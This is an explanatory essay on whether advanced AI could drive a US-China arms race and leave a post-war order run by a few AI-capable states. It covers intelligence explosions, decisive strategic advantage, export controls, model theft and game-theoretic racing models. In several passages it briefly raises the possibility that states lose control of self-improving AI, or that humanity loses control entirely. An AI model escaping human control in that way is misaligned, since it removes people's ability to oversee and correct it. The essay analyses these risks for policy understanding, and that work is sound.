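# Could advanced AI lead to a great-power arms race and a post-war order dominated by a few AI-capable states?

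## What does the claim say, and what must be known to judge it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines that do tasks people do by thinking, such as writing a program or recognising a ship in a satellite photograph. The strongest systems of the 2020s are general-purpose models, which companies train at great expense and customers use for thousands of unrelated jobs, including military ones. Many strategists, AI researchers and officials expect states to compete for power through these systems. They fear that the competition could end in war or in AI that nobody controls, and that the few states with the strongest AI would set the international rules afterwards.

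The fear contains four separate claims, which people usually present as a chain:

1. States race each other for military power through AI.
2. A lead in that race can be decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.
3. Racing makes accidents or war likelier.
4. Whoever wins the race, or survives the war, sets the terms for everyone else.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the next. Understanding why requires some terms from computer science and some from the Cold War.

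### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, so a system leaves the category when enough others overtake it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A single system would qualify if it could audit a bank as well as a leading accountant, design a bridge as well as a leading engineer, and match the leading people in most other professions. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might design in a week a missile defence that would take a nation's engineers decades. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They treat superintelligence as a theoretical possibility for now, though they note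 that a few researchers think AGI is already here.

The US government has made the meaning of "superintelligence" less clear. In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force, according to *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an analysis from Vietnam's state radio, VOV. So when the White House claims leadership in superintelligence, it may mean only that American AI is good.

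An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human and its owner runs 10,000 copies. On paper, that equals a million human researchers. The argument would hold with far less than a millionfold speed-up, since even a tenfold one would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Much then depends on whether the gains lead to further gains or soon level off.

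Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. A warehouse with 100,000 of these chips has a large amount of compute. Compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many chips it has as well as how good its models are.

The debate also uses three older strategic terms. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. For example, a state may build a missile shield only to protect its cities, but its neighbour sees its own missiles losing their power to deter and builds more. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Missile submarines hidden in the deep ocean provide it, and much of the argument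 about AI concerns whether AI could find them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas it launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. That attack would have been preventive, since China did not yet have a bomb.

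An AI-capable state can build frontier AI, or run it without another state's permission. The United States is one, but a country whose ministries rent an American model over the internet is not, because the US government could order the supplier to cut the service. A government that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on its own chips is a borderline case. It needs nobody's permission, but it is AI-capable only while that model stays at the frontier.

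### Three contests under one name

"AI race" can mean a competition to build weapons that use AI, such as drones that choose their own targets or software that recommends strikes to a commander. Such a competition is an arms race in the strict sense if each side builds these weapons because the other does.

More often the phrase refers to a technology race, the wider contest over chips, data centres, electricity, models and their use across the economy. How countries compare in this race depends heavily on what one counts. VOV, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, puts the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026, but according to the same analysis, the United States has 5,427 data centres, ten times as many as any other country.

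The third contest is the attempt to build superintelligence first. It is the only one of the three with anything like an end point, and arguments that a lead could be decisive rely mostly on it. It is also the hardest to observe, because a company working toward superintelligence does much the same things as one training a better commercial model.

Political speech often blurs the three. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a language model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the US Senate, repeated the description of it as AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Within days, a commercial product had become a sign of national danger. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, use the episode to ask how real the race is. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks what a country leads in, by how much and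 for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He still takes the competition seriously and thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

Evidence about one contest is therefore weak evidence about another. A government that spends heavily on military drones may not be trying to build superintelligence, and a country that leads in chatbots could still lose a war.

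### Where the chain can break

The race might not exist, at least in its most dangerous form. Rendall and colleagues find that, in public, China does not obviously talk or act like a country trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But a decisive lead could appear without a race between governments, for instance as a by-product of companies competing for customers.

Alternatively, the race might be real but the prize smaller than the racers think. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or exists and asks what its owner would gain. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases this might not work at all.

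Even if AI gave the winner less of an advantage than expected, the race would not be safe, because states act on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a disarming first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Refuting the argument for decisive advantage therefore does not rule out the danger of war.

Racing might also end peacefully. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades and came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, but they never fought a full-scale war with each other. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, say AGI could ease tensions by helping to monitor arms control agreements, reducing misperception and letting states make promises they could not break. Nobody has shown that these possible benefits outweigh the dangers.

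Finally, a winner may not get to set any terms. It might lose control of its own AI. It might also collapse internally, a problem that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) raises about any state that wins. And if the war wrecked both sides' data centres and chip plants, the survivors would have little AI left to dominate anyone with.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. On these numbers, the complete story is unlikely even though every step is plausible.

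The chance of the final outcome could exceed that 24%, because a few states could come to dominate without any accident or war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an economic route. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more chips effectively has more workers and can outcompete others in trade. CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and two of them, faster growth and influence over the information people see, need no fighting. Amadori and colleagues describe proposals for a diplomatic route, in which a coalition of democracies gets far enough ahead to press all other countries into a non-proliferation regime. Those countries might find this much better than a war, but they would still be living under terms set by the coalition.

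### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored its political consequences in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom reasoned that if one project reached an intelligence explosion well before the others, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The project could be a company's as easily as a government's. Whether one project ended up alone in the lead depended mostly on speed, since a faster final stage of development would reduce the head start it needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to countries. His essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argued that a lead of only months could be decisive and that the United States should compete fiercely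 for it. Once American victory was clear, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits on the technology. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war first.

Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The strategy papers of 2025 were partly a reaction to this. Hendrycks and colleagues agreed that a sole owner of superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, but they thought China would never wait for that to happen. They proposed instead that states deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, and called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Amadori and colleagues then sorted expert opinion into doctrines. Experts who hold the dominance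 doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress but think humanity will lose control of the result, so no human winner will set the terms. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without giving anyone a weapon that beats all others, so no one gains a decisive lead. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between these positions.

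### AI and its main actors in late 2026

By late 2026 AI was doing a real share of the work that improves AI, with people still in charge of it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) finished 46% of two-to-four-hour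 research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, by the company's own estimate in *Research acceleration* (2026). AI's judgment lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of its November evaluations, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. His objection counts against forecasts that extend those trends, and less against the OpenAI figures, since he relies on OpenAI's data himself.

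The United States and China lead the field. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged other countries to use open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, and has offered to help developing nations with it. The offer is generous and also spreads Chinese technology. CNAS judges that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim there that it is in Silicon Valley.

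Companies, rather than either government, build most of the frontier systems. *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach because they can develop new models and know their weaknesses. The companies also compete with each other. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as a way to avoid helping other AI developers, which include its American competitors. Company leaders also disagree with the politicians about where AI is heading. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on deterrence by sabotage and now heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", using the term in its technical sense. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his warning that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

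European states count as middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not build frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China. The European Union has a binding law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons. Japan, India and South Korea are middle powers too. Taiwan is a special case because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island as its own.

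## Are the United States and China already in an AI arms race?

In 1909 British ministers debated whether to order four or six new battleships, then ordered eight because they feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted. The naval rivalry between the two countries is a standard example of an arms race, and it suggests three conditions for one. The countries must be rivals, each preparing for a possible war with the other. Their efforts must have a military purpose. And each must adjust its effort in response to the other's, as Britain did in 1909.

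The hardest condition to prove is that each country is responding to the other's effort. Governments also buy weapons because old ones wear out or because they have learned from other countries' wars. The best evidence is an official citing the rival as the reason for a programme, or a programme changing after the rival's does. This evidence has to come from both sides, because a country can expand its programme to compete with a rival that is not expanding its own.

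### Military AI

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. The command would have a four-star leader and some of the powers of a separate military service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The United States has 11 such top-level commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019.

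The Pentagon plans to have the new command operating by 1 October 2027, according to a department statement relayed by ExecutiveGov (2026, *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*), but Congress still has to approve it. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar command into its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). An interim body called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, and its leaders issued a memo with near-term deadlines two months after Hegseth's speech (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

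For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). That is almost 240 times as much, but one office's growth is a poor measure of growth in the whole effort. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon wants to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). All the drone and counter-drone items in the request total about $74 billion, but that includes more than AI, because people steer many drones by remote control.

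Congress may not provide all of this. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. By late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Republicans thought the administration's $350 billion defence reconciliation bill was close to failing, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January.

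China is less clearly the reason for the build-up. Hegseth's main example was Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* in The Straits Times. The first big deliveries went to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. In 2026 the Pentagon sent it more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov lists the Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, and the European Command among the next recipients.

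American officials do name China in other decisions. The United States declined to support an international resolution on autonomous weapons, citing the need to keep a technological lead over competitors such as China and Russia, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. In June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum also orders them to protect those models from Chinese distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

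China's 2019 defence white paper also names the United States, accusing it of seeking absolute military superiority. It warns that China could suffer a technological surprise or fall a generation behind, and says that "intelligent" warfare is on the horizon. In Chinese doctrine, "informationised" warfare uses networks and sensors to link forces together, and "intelligent" warfare is the next stage, in which AI increasingly helps to direct them.

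Chinese purchases are much harder to count, because Beijing does not publish a breakdown of its military budget like the Pentagon's. For *Harnessed Lightning*, a Georgetown University study, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state arms companies awarded in 2020, and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That figure is not comparable to the Pentagon's $74 billion, because the two are seven budget years apart and count different things. The study shows that China was buying AI for its armed forces well before the current American build-up.

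Military AI clearly meets the conditions of rivalry and military purpose. It less clearly meets the third condition, that each side's effort is a response to the other's. Each government cites the other as a reason for arming, but nobody has shown that a particular Chinese programme caused a particular American one, and the war in Ukraine alone might have led both countries to buy drones. "Arms race" is still a fair description, as long as it doesn't imply the ship-for-ship matching of 1909.

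### The technology contest

Private AI investment in 2025 totaled $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. These figures come from *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's summary of its 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

Lynch warns that the ratio probably understates Chinese spending, because the Chinese government also invests through state "guidance funds". These funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, or about $38 billion a year. If, for illustration, a tenth of that went to AI, it would add roughly $4 billion a year to the Chinese total, and the American lead in spending would still be very large.

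The US lead in performance is much smaller. Arena is a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 there, 2.7% higher than the 1,464 scored by the best Chinese model, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance (The Next Web, 2026).

But the percentage gap between two Arena scores means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction about which answer people prefer. The difference in points is more useful. Arena's scale follows the Elo system from chess, in which a model that leads another by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. For a 39-point lead, that is about 56%. In May 2023, the best American model had more than 1,300 points and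 the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), so the American model should have won at least 85% of the votes.

China had therefore nearly caught up by this measure, but voters on a website do not test whether a model can plan a military operation or run a research project. The data are from March 2026, and one strong release from either side could change the ranking. Lynch notes that American and Chinese models had swapped places at the top several times since early 2025.

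China is ahead in some uses of AI other than chatbots. It accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). It also leads in AI publications and patents, while the United States produces more of the top models and more influential patents. Many Chinese companies release open models, which spread Chinese technology but also let American competitors study and copy it.

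Both governments want to lead. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A US executive order of June 2026 says that cybersecurity should enhance "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026), and Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The difference in wording may matter, because a country can be the main centre of an industry without dominating other countries, as Switzerland is for expensive watches. But China's plan also calls for sharing technology between civilian and military users, so its economic and military goals overlap.

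Export controls are the part of this contest that most resembles an arms race, because each side's efforts prompt more from the other, although the chips involved have civilian as well as military uses. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, giving China's military modernisation as a reason. The rules required a licence for chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded by making versions for China that fell just below the limits, and the US government lowered the limits a year later. China put more money into its domestic chip industry, setting up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (then about $47 billion) in May 2024.

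The United States has since relaxed the controls several times. In December 2025 it decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is far more powerful than the versions designed to fit the old limits, under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race. Supporters of the sales see them as a way of competing, because Chinese companies that can buy good American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones, which keeps China dependent on an American supplier. The sales are still risky, because the same chips help China build better models now.

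The United States and China are in a technology race that is partly military. Both governments treat AI as a source of national power and respond to each other's moves, particularly on chips. Most of the money, though, comes from companies and investors who want customers.

### Superintelligence

In 2024, a congressional commission called for an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. This was the strongest official American support for racing to more advanced AI, but the commission can only advise, and it did not ask for superintelligence.

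Since then, the word "superintelligence" has become common among American officials, which makes their intentions harder to judge. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*). In November the head of the US Air Force promised to "aggressively pursue super intelligence", according to Defense Daily.

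The name of Clayton's force is weak evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence in the technical sense, even though these statements sound like an open declaration that the race is on. Trump had already told federal agencies to use "superintelligence" as their ordinary word for AI. Hegseth used it that way when he announced the new command, saying that superintelligence, along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, had already made cheap precision weapons possible. No AI far beyond human ability exists, so he must have meant the AI that armies have today. Budgets, chips and orders to laboratories would be better evidence of what the government is trying to build.

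Not all American policy is aimed at speed, either. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June directives, including NSPM-11, as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first left AI companies largely free. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says that AI in military use must be robust, steerable and controllable. A government can want this control and still want to be ahead of its rivals in AI.

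There is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. China's AI models, for example, include open ones, although a government that expected its best AI to give it power over every rival would have a strong reason to keep that AI at home. Companies in both countries are trying to build superintelligence, or something close to it, but on the public evidence their governments do not yet meet the test for an arms race over it.

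### Is the race story a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the mistake is more than loose wording. In a chapter called *The most dangerous fiction*, he concludes that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Its companies know more about AI than the officials they advise, and they gain if fear of China leads to lighter regulation. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to sell exaggerated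 a foreign threat. They accept that some of the people who warn about China believe what they say.

A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but the claim may still be true. The political scientist Graham Allison, who does not sell AI products, puts AI at the centre of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison could be right even if China has no plan to build superintelligence. If the two countries are already rivals for first place in the world, either could decide that it needs the strongest AI.

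Other objections to Ó hÉigeartaigh concern the evidence. Outsiders know what Chinese leaders say in public but very little of what they decide in private, and governments have hidden large programmes before. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Rendall and colleagues limit their own claim to China's public behaviour. They also point to an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", which at least suggests that Chinese thinking is not fixed.

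Governments could also act on a change in intentions faster than in past arms races. Battleships required shipyards and years of construction that foreign spies could easily watch, but a government that wanted superintelligence could begin by ordering existing companies to pool their researchers and data centres, which would be much harder to detect.

This argument has a limit, because if export controls have left China short of chips, a secret order from Beijing to race would not close the gap immediately. Relaxing those controls makes a sudden Chinese sprint easier, so anyone who fears one has good reason to oppose the chip sales. A sprint would also be difficult to hide completely. Leading Chinese companies might stop publishing their models, well-known researchers might stop appearing at conferences, or the state might take chips away from commercial users. Any of these would be stronger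 evidence of a race than official speeches about AI leadership.

For now, Rendall and colleagues have the better reading of the public record, and the CNAS study's view of Beijing's priorities is compatible with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word "fiction" fits the most extreme version of the story, in which China already has a plan to rule through superintelligence, but not the open competition between the two governments over chips and military AI.

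### How belief in a race can start one

Rendall and colleagues worry most that if American officials act on the arms race story anyway, Beijing might conclude that it has to race, even if it had not planned to.

A small model shows how this works. Suppose that two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or hold back, and that each gives the outcomes these scores:

- 4 if both hold back
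- 3 if it races alone
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it holds back while the other races

Both countries like mutual restraint best, but neither knows what the other will do. Racing is worth 3 to a country if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, while holding back is worth 4 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival races. If a country thinks the chance that its rival will race is p, racing is therefore worth 3 − p on average and holding back is worth 4 − 4p, so racing is better when p is greater than one third. A few alarming intelligence reports could raise a government's estimate from 30% to 40%, which would be enough to make it race. Once one country starts, its rival no longer has to guess and does better to race as well, which leaves each with 2 instead of the 4 they could have had.

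The numbers are invented, but something similar happened with the original Manhattan Project, when a race against Germany helped start one with the Soviet Union. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared Germany would get one first. By 1942 the German army had given up hope of building a bomb in time to affect the war, but the American project continued even after its leaders learned that Germany was far behind. Soviet spies kept Moscow informed about the project, and after the United States bombed Hiroshima in 1945, Stalin gave his own bomb programme, which had barely begun, the highest priority.

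In the model, better information could prevent this. If each country could see that the other was holding back, p would fall below one third and both would stay at 4. Such reassurance is hard to provide with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI systems the way inspectors count planes or missiles.

Reassurance also stops working if the gain from racing alone is large enough. If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing beats holding back whatever the rival does, so each country would race even if it were certain that the other would not. People who believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage think the real situation is like this, and they would see proof that China is holding back as a reason to hurry.

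## Could a lead in AI give one state decisive military power?

How much a country would gain by racing alone depends on whether its lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom defined this as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it as the ability to get one's way through every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Both definitions require far more than having the world's best armed forces. The United States had those in 2021, when it withdrew from Afghanistan and the Taliban took over.

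Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that supporters of racing tend to merge. The first is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive military advantage. The second is that the United States, in today's world, could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment. Someone could accept the first claim but see no case for a crash programme now because they expect nobody to build the AI for 200 years.

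### The argument step by step

The argument starts with an intelligence explosion, in which the number of human experts no longer limits progress. According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters expect AI to loosen other limits too, for example by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. The argument assumes that a shortage of researchers is the main limit on AI progress, or that AI can soon remove the other limits. If new chips and power stations still take years to build, a million artificial researchers could spend much of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments on.

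A small lead then becomes a large one. The country that automates research first improves its AI faster, which speeds up its research again, while its rival still relies on people. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. That prediction is about later years, so it has not failed yet, but in March 2026 the best Chinese model was still close behind the best American one in public voting. The lead will widen only if each improvement speeds up the next by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down, and if rivals can't copy the results.

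In the next step of the argument, AI speeds up weapons research as it sped up AI research. Supporters have in mind weapons such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop a rival from retaliating, and "fog-of-war machines" that make a rival's information about the battlefield worthless. This step assumes that such weapons are possible and that researchers can develop them without many years of physical tests. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down.

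The leading state must then build the new weapons in large numbers and train its forces to use them, before its rivals find a defence or attack first. Finally, those forces must be able to defeat or disarm every rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison overstates the role of technology, since the Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic weakened the Aztecs.

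### What a seven-month lead is worth

A rival's delay matters much more when AI improves faster. Suppose a rival is seven months behind the leader. (The seven months are an assumption, because nobody has a reliable figure for the real gap.) If some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, the rival has 2^(−7/4), or about 30%, of the leader's level. If the measure doubles every month, the rival has 2^(−7), or less than 1%.

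The leader's relative advantage grows only if it speeds up before its rival does. If both countries keep doubling every four months, a rival seven months behind stays at 30% of the leader's level. But if the leader automates its research and progresses ten times as fast as before, and the rival reaches the same stage seven months later, the leader makes 70 months of progress at the old rate in the meantime, or almost six years' worth. This is the best reason to think that a lead of months could be decisive.

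But the 30% and 1% figures compare AI capability, not military power. If capability is measured by the length of the programming tasks an AI can finish, for example, an army whose AI can finish tasks three times as long is not three times as strong. In some military jobs, better AI also stops helping much past a certain point, such as when a drone can reliably tell a tank from a tractor. Armies also need ammunition, ships and trained people, none of which double every four months.

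A more useful comparison is between the lead and the time it takes to turn an idea into a weapon in service. If a new weapon takes three years, a rival seven months behind in AI will have equally good AI 29 months before the weapon enters service, and can use that AI to design a defence. If AI cuts the three years to six months, the weapon enters service a month before the rival's AI has caught up. The leader therefore has to speed up testing and production as well as research.

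The size of a state's lead matters more than whether it is the first to reach AGI or superintelligence. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States would not automatically become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI* with numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one only slightly behind.

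### Can the leader stay ahead?

Catching up is often cheaper than leading, because the follower already knows what works and can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work suggesting that developers gain less and less capability from adding chips and data, which would make it even harder for a leader to pull away.

Spies could close the gap more suddenly by copying a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and they are very unlikely to reach level four or five through a few months of quick fixes.

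In the example above, suppose the rival steals a one-month-old model. With a doubling time of four months, the rival jumps from 30% of the leader's level to 84%. With a doubling time of one month, the rival jumps from under 1% to 50%, but quickly falls behind again unless it can keep stealing models.

A state that stole a model would also need enough chips to run it. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even with the same models as the United States. If it had a tenth of the chips, it could run roughly a tenth as many copies, so its automated research would be slower from the start. The leader could also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its security. Today, espionage is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, but this objection could weaken if companies secured their models before an intelligence explosion began.

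Another way to keep a lead is to hide it. A company can use its best model internally for months without releasing it, and public rankings would not include it. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough might surprise them. But he expects an intelligence explosion to take months or years, long enough for China to notice. A spy who can steal a model can probably also report how good it is.

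Extremely fast AI progress might keep the leading country ahead of rivals that steal its AI or try to catch up, but the country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes a loss of control more likely, because development becomes faster and less cautious. The country might therefore lose control of its AI under the same conditions that would give it the largest lead.

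### From an idea to an army

The political scientist James Fearon made the most detailed case against decisive advantage in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution," a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Part of Fearon's case, separate from nuclear weapons, is that ideas from AI are hard to turn into military power. Even if AI found a brilliant way to make swarms of drones work together, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of small decisions about training, supply and command. The people involved want different things and don't tell each other everything they know. Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whoever uses AI to make the defence industry far more efficient, which he sees mainly as a political and organisational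 problem.

The enemy adapts in the meantime. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides began to jam drones' signals and hang nets to catch them as drones became more important. Any system that gives one army a large advantage becomes its enemy's main target, so the army needs constant replacements and can run out of drones even if an AI commands them very well.

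People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI will transform production too. In an industrial explosion, robots build factories that make more robots, and output grows until energy or raw materials run short. If a country's output doubled every year, it would be 32 times as high after five years. A rival growing at 5% a year would produce only 28% more than at the start. With a gap like that, the leader could lose most of its weapons and replace them.

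Nothing in physics obviously rules out an industrial explosion, but the existing economy has to build the first round of factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed slowly compared with AI software. China's lead in industrial robots might let it begin an industrial explosion sooner than the United States, even if American AI models were better. The new factories would also be easy to see from space, so a secret industrial explosion is much less plausible than secret progress in software.

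### The nuclear test

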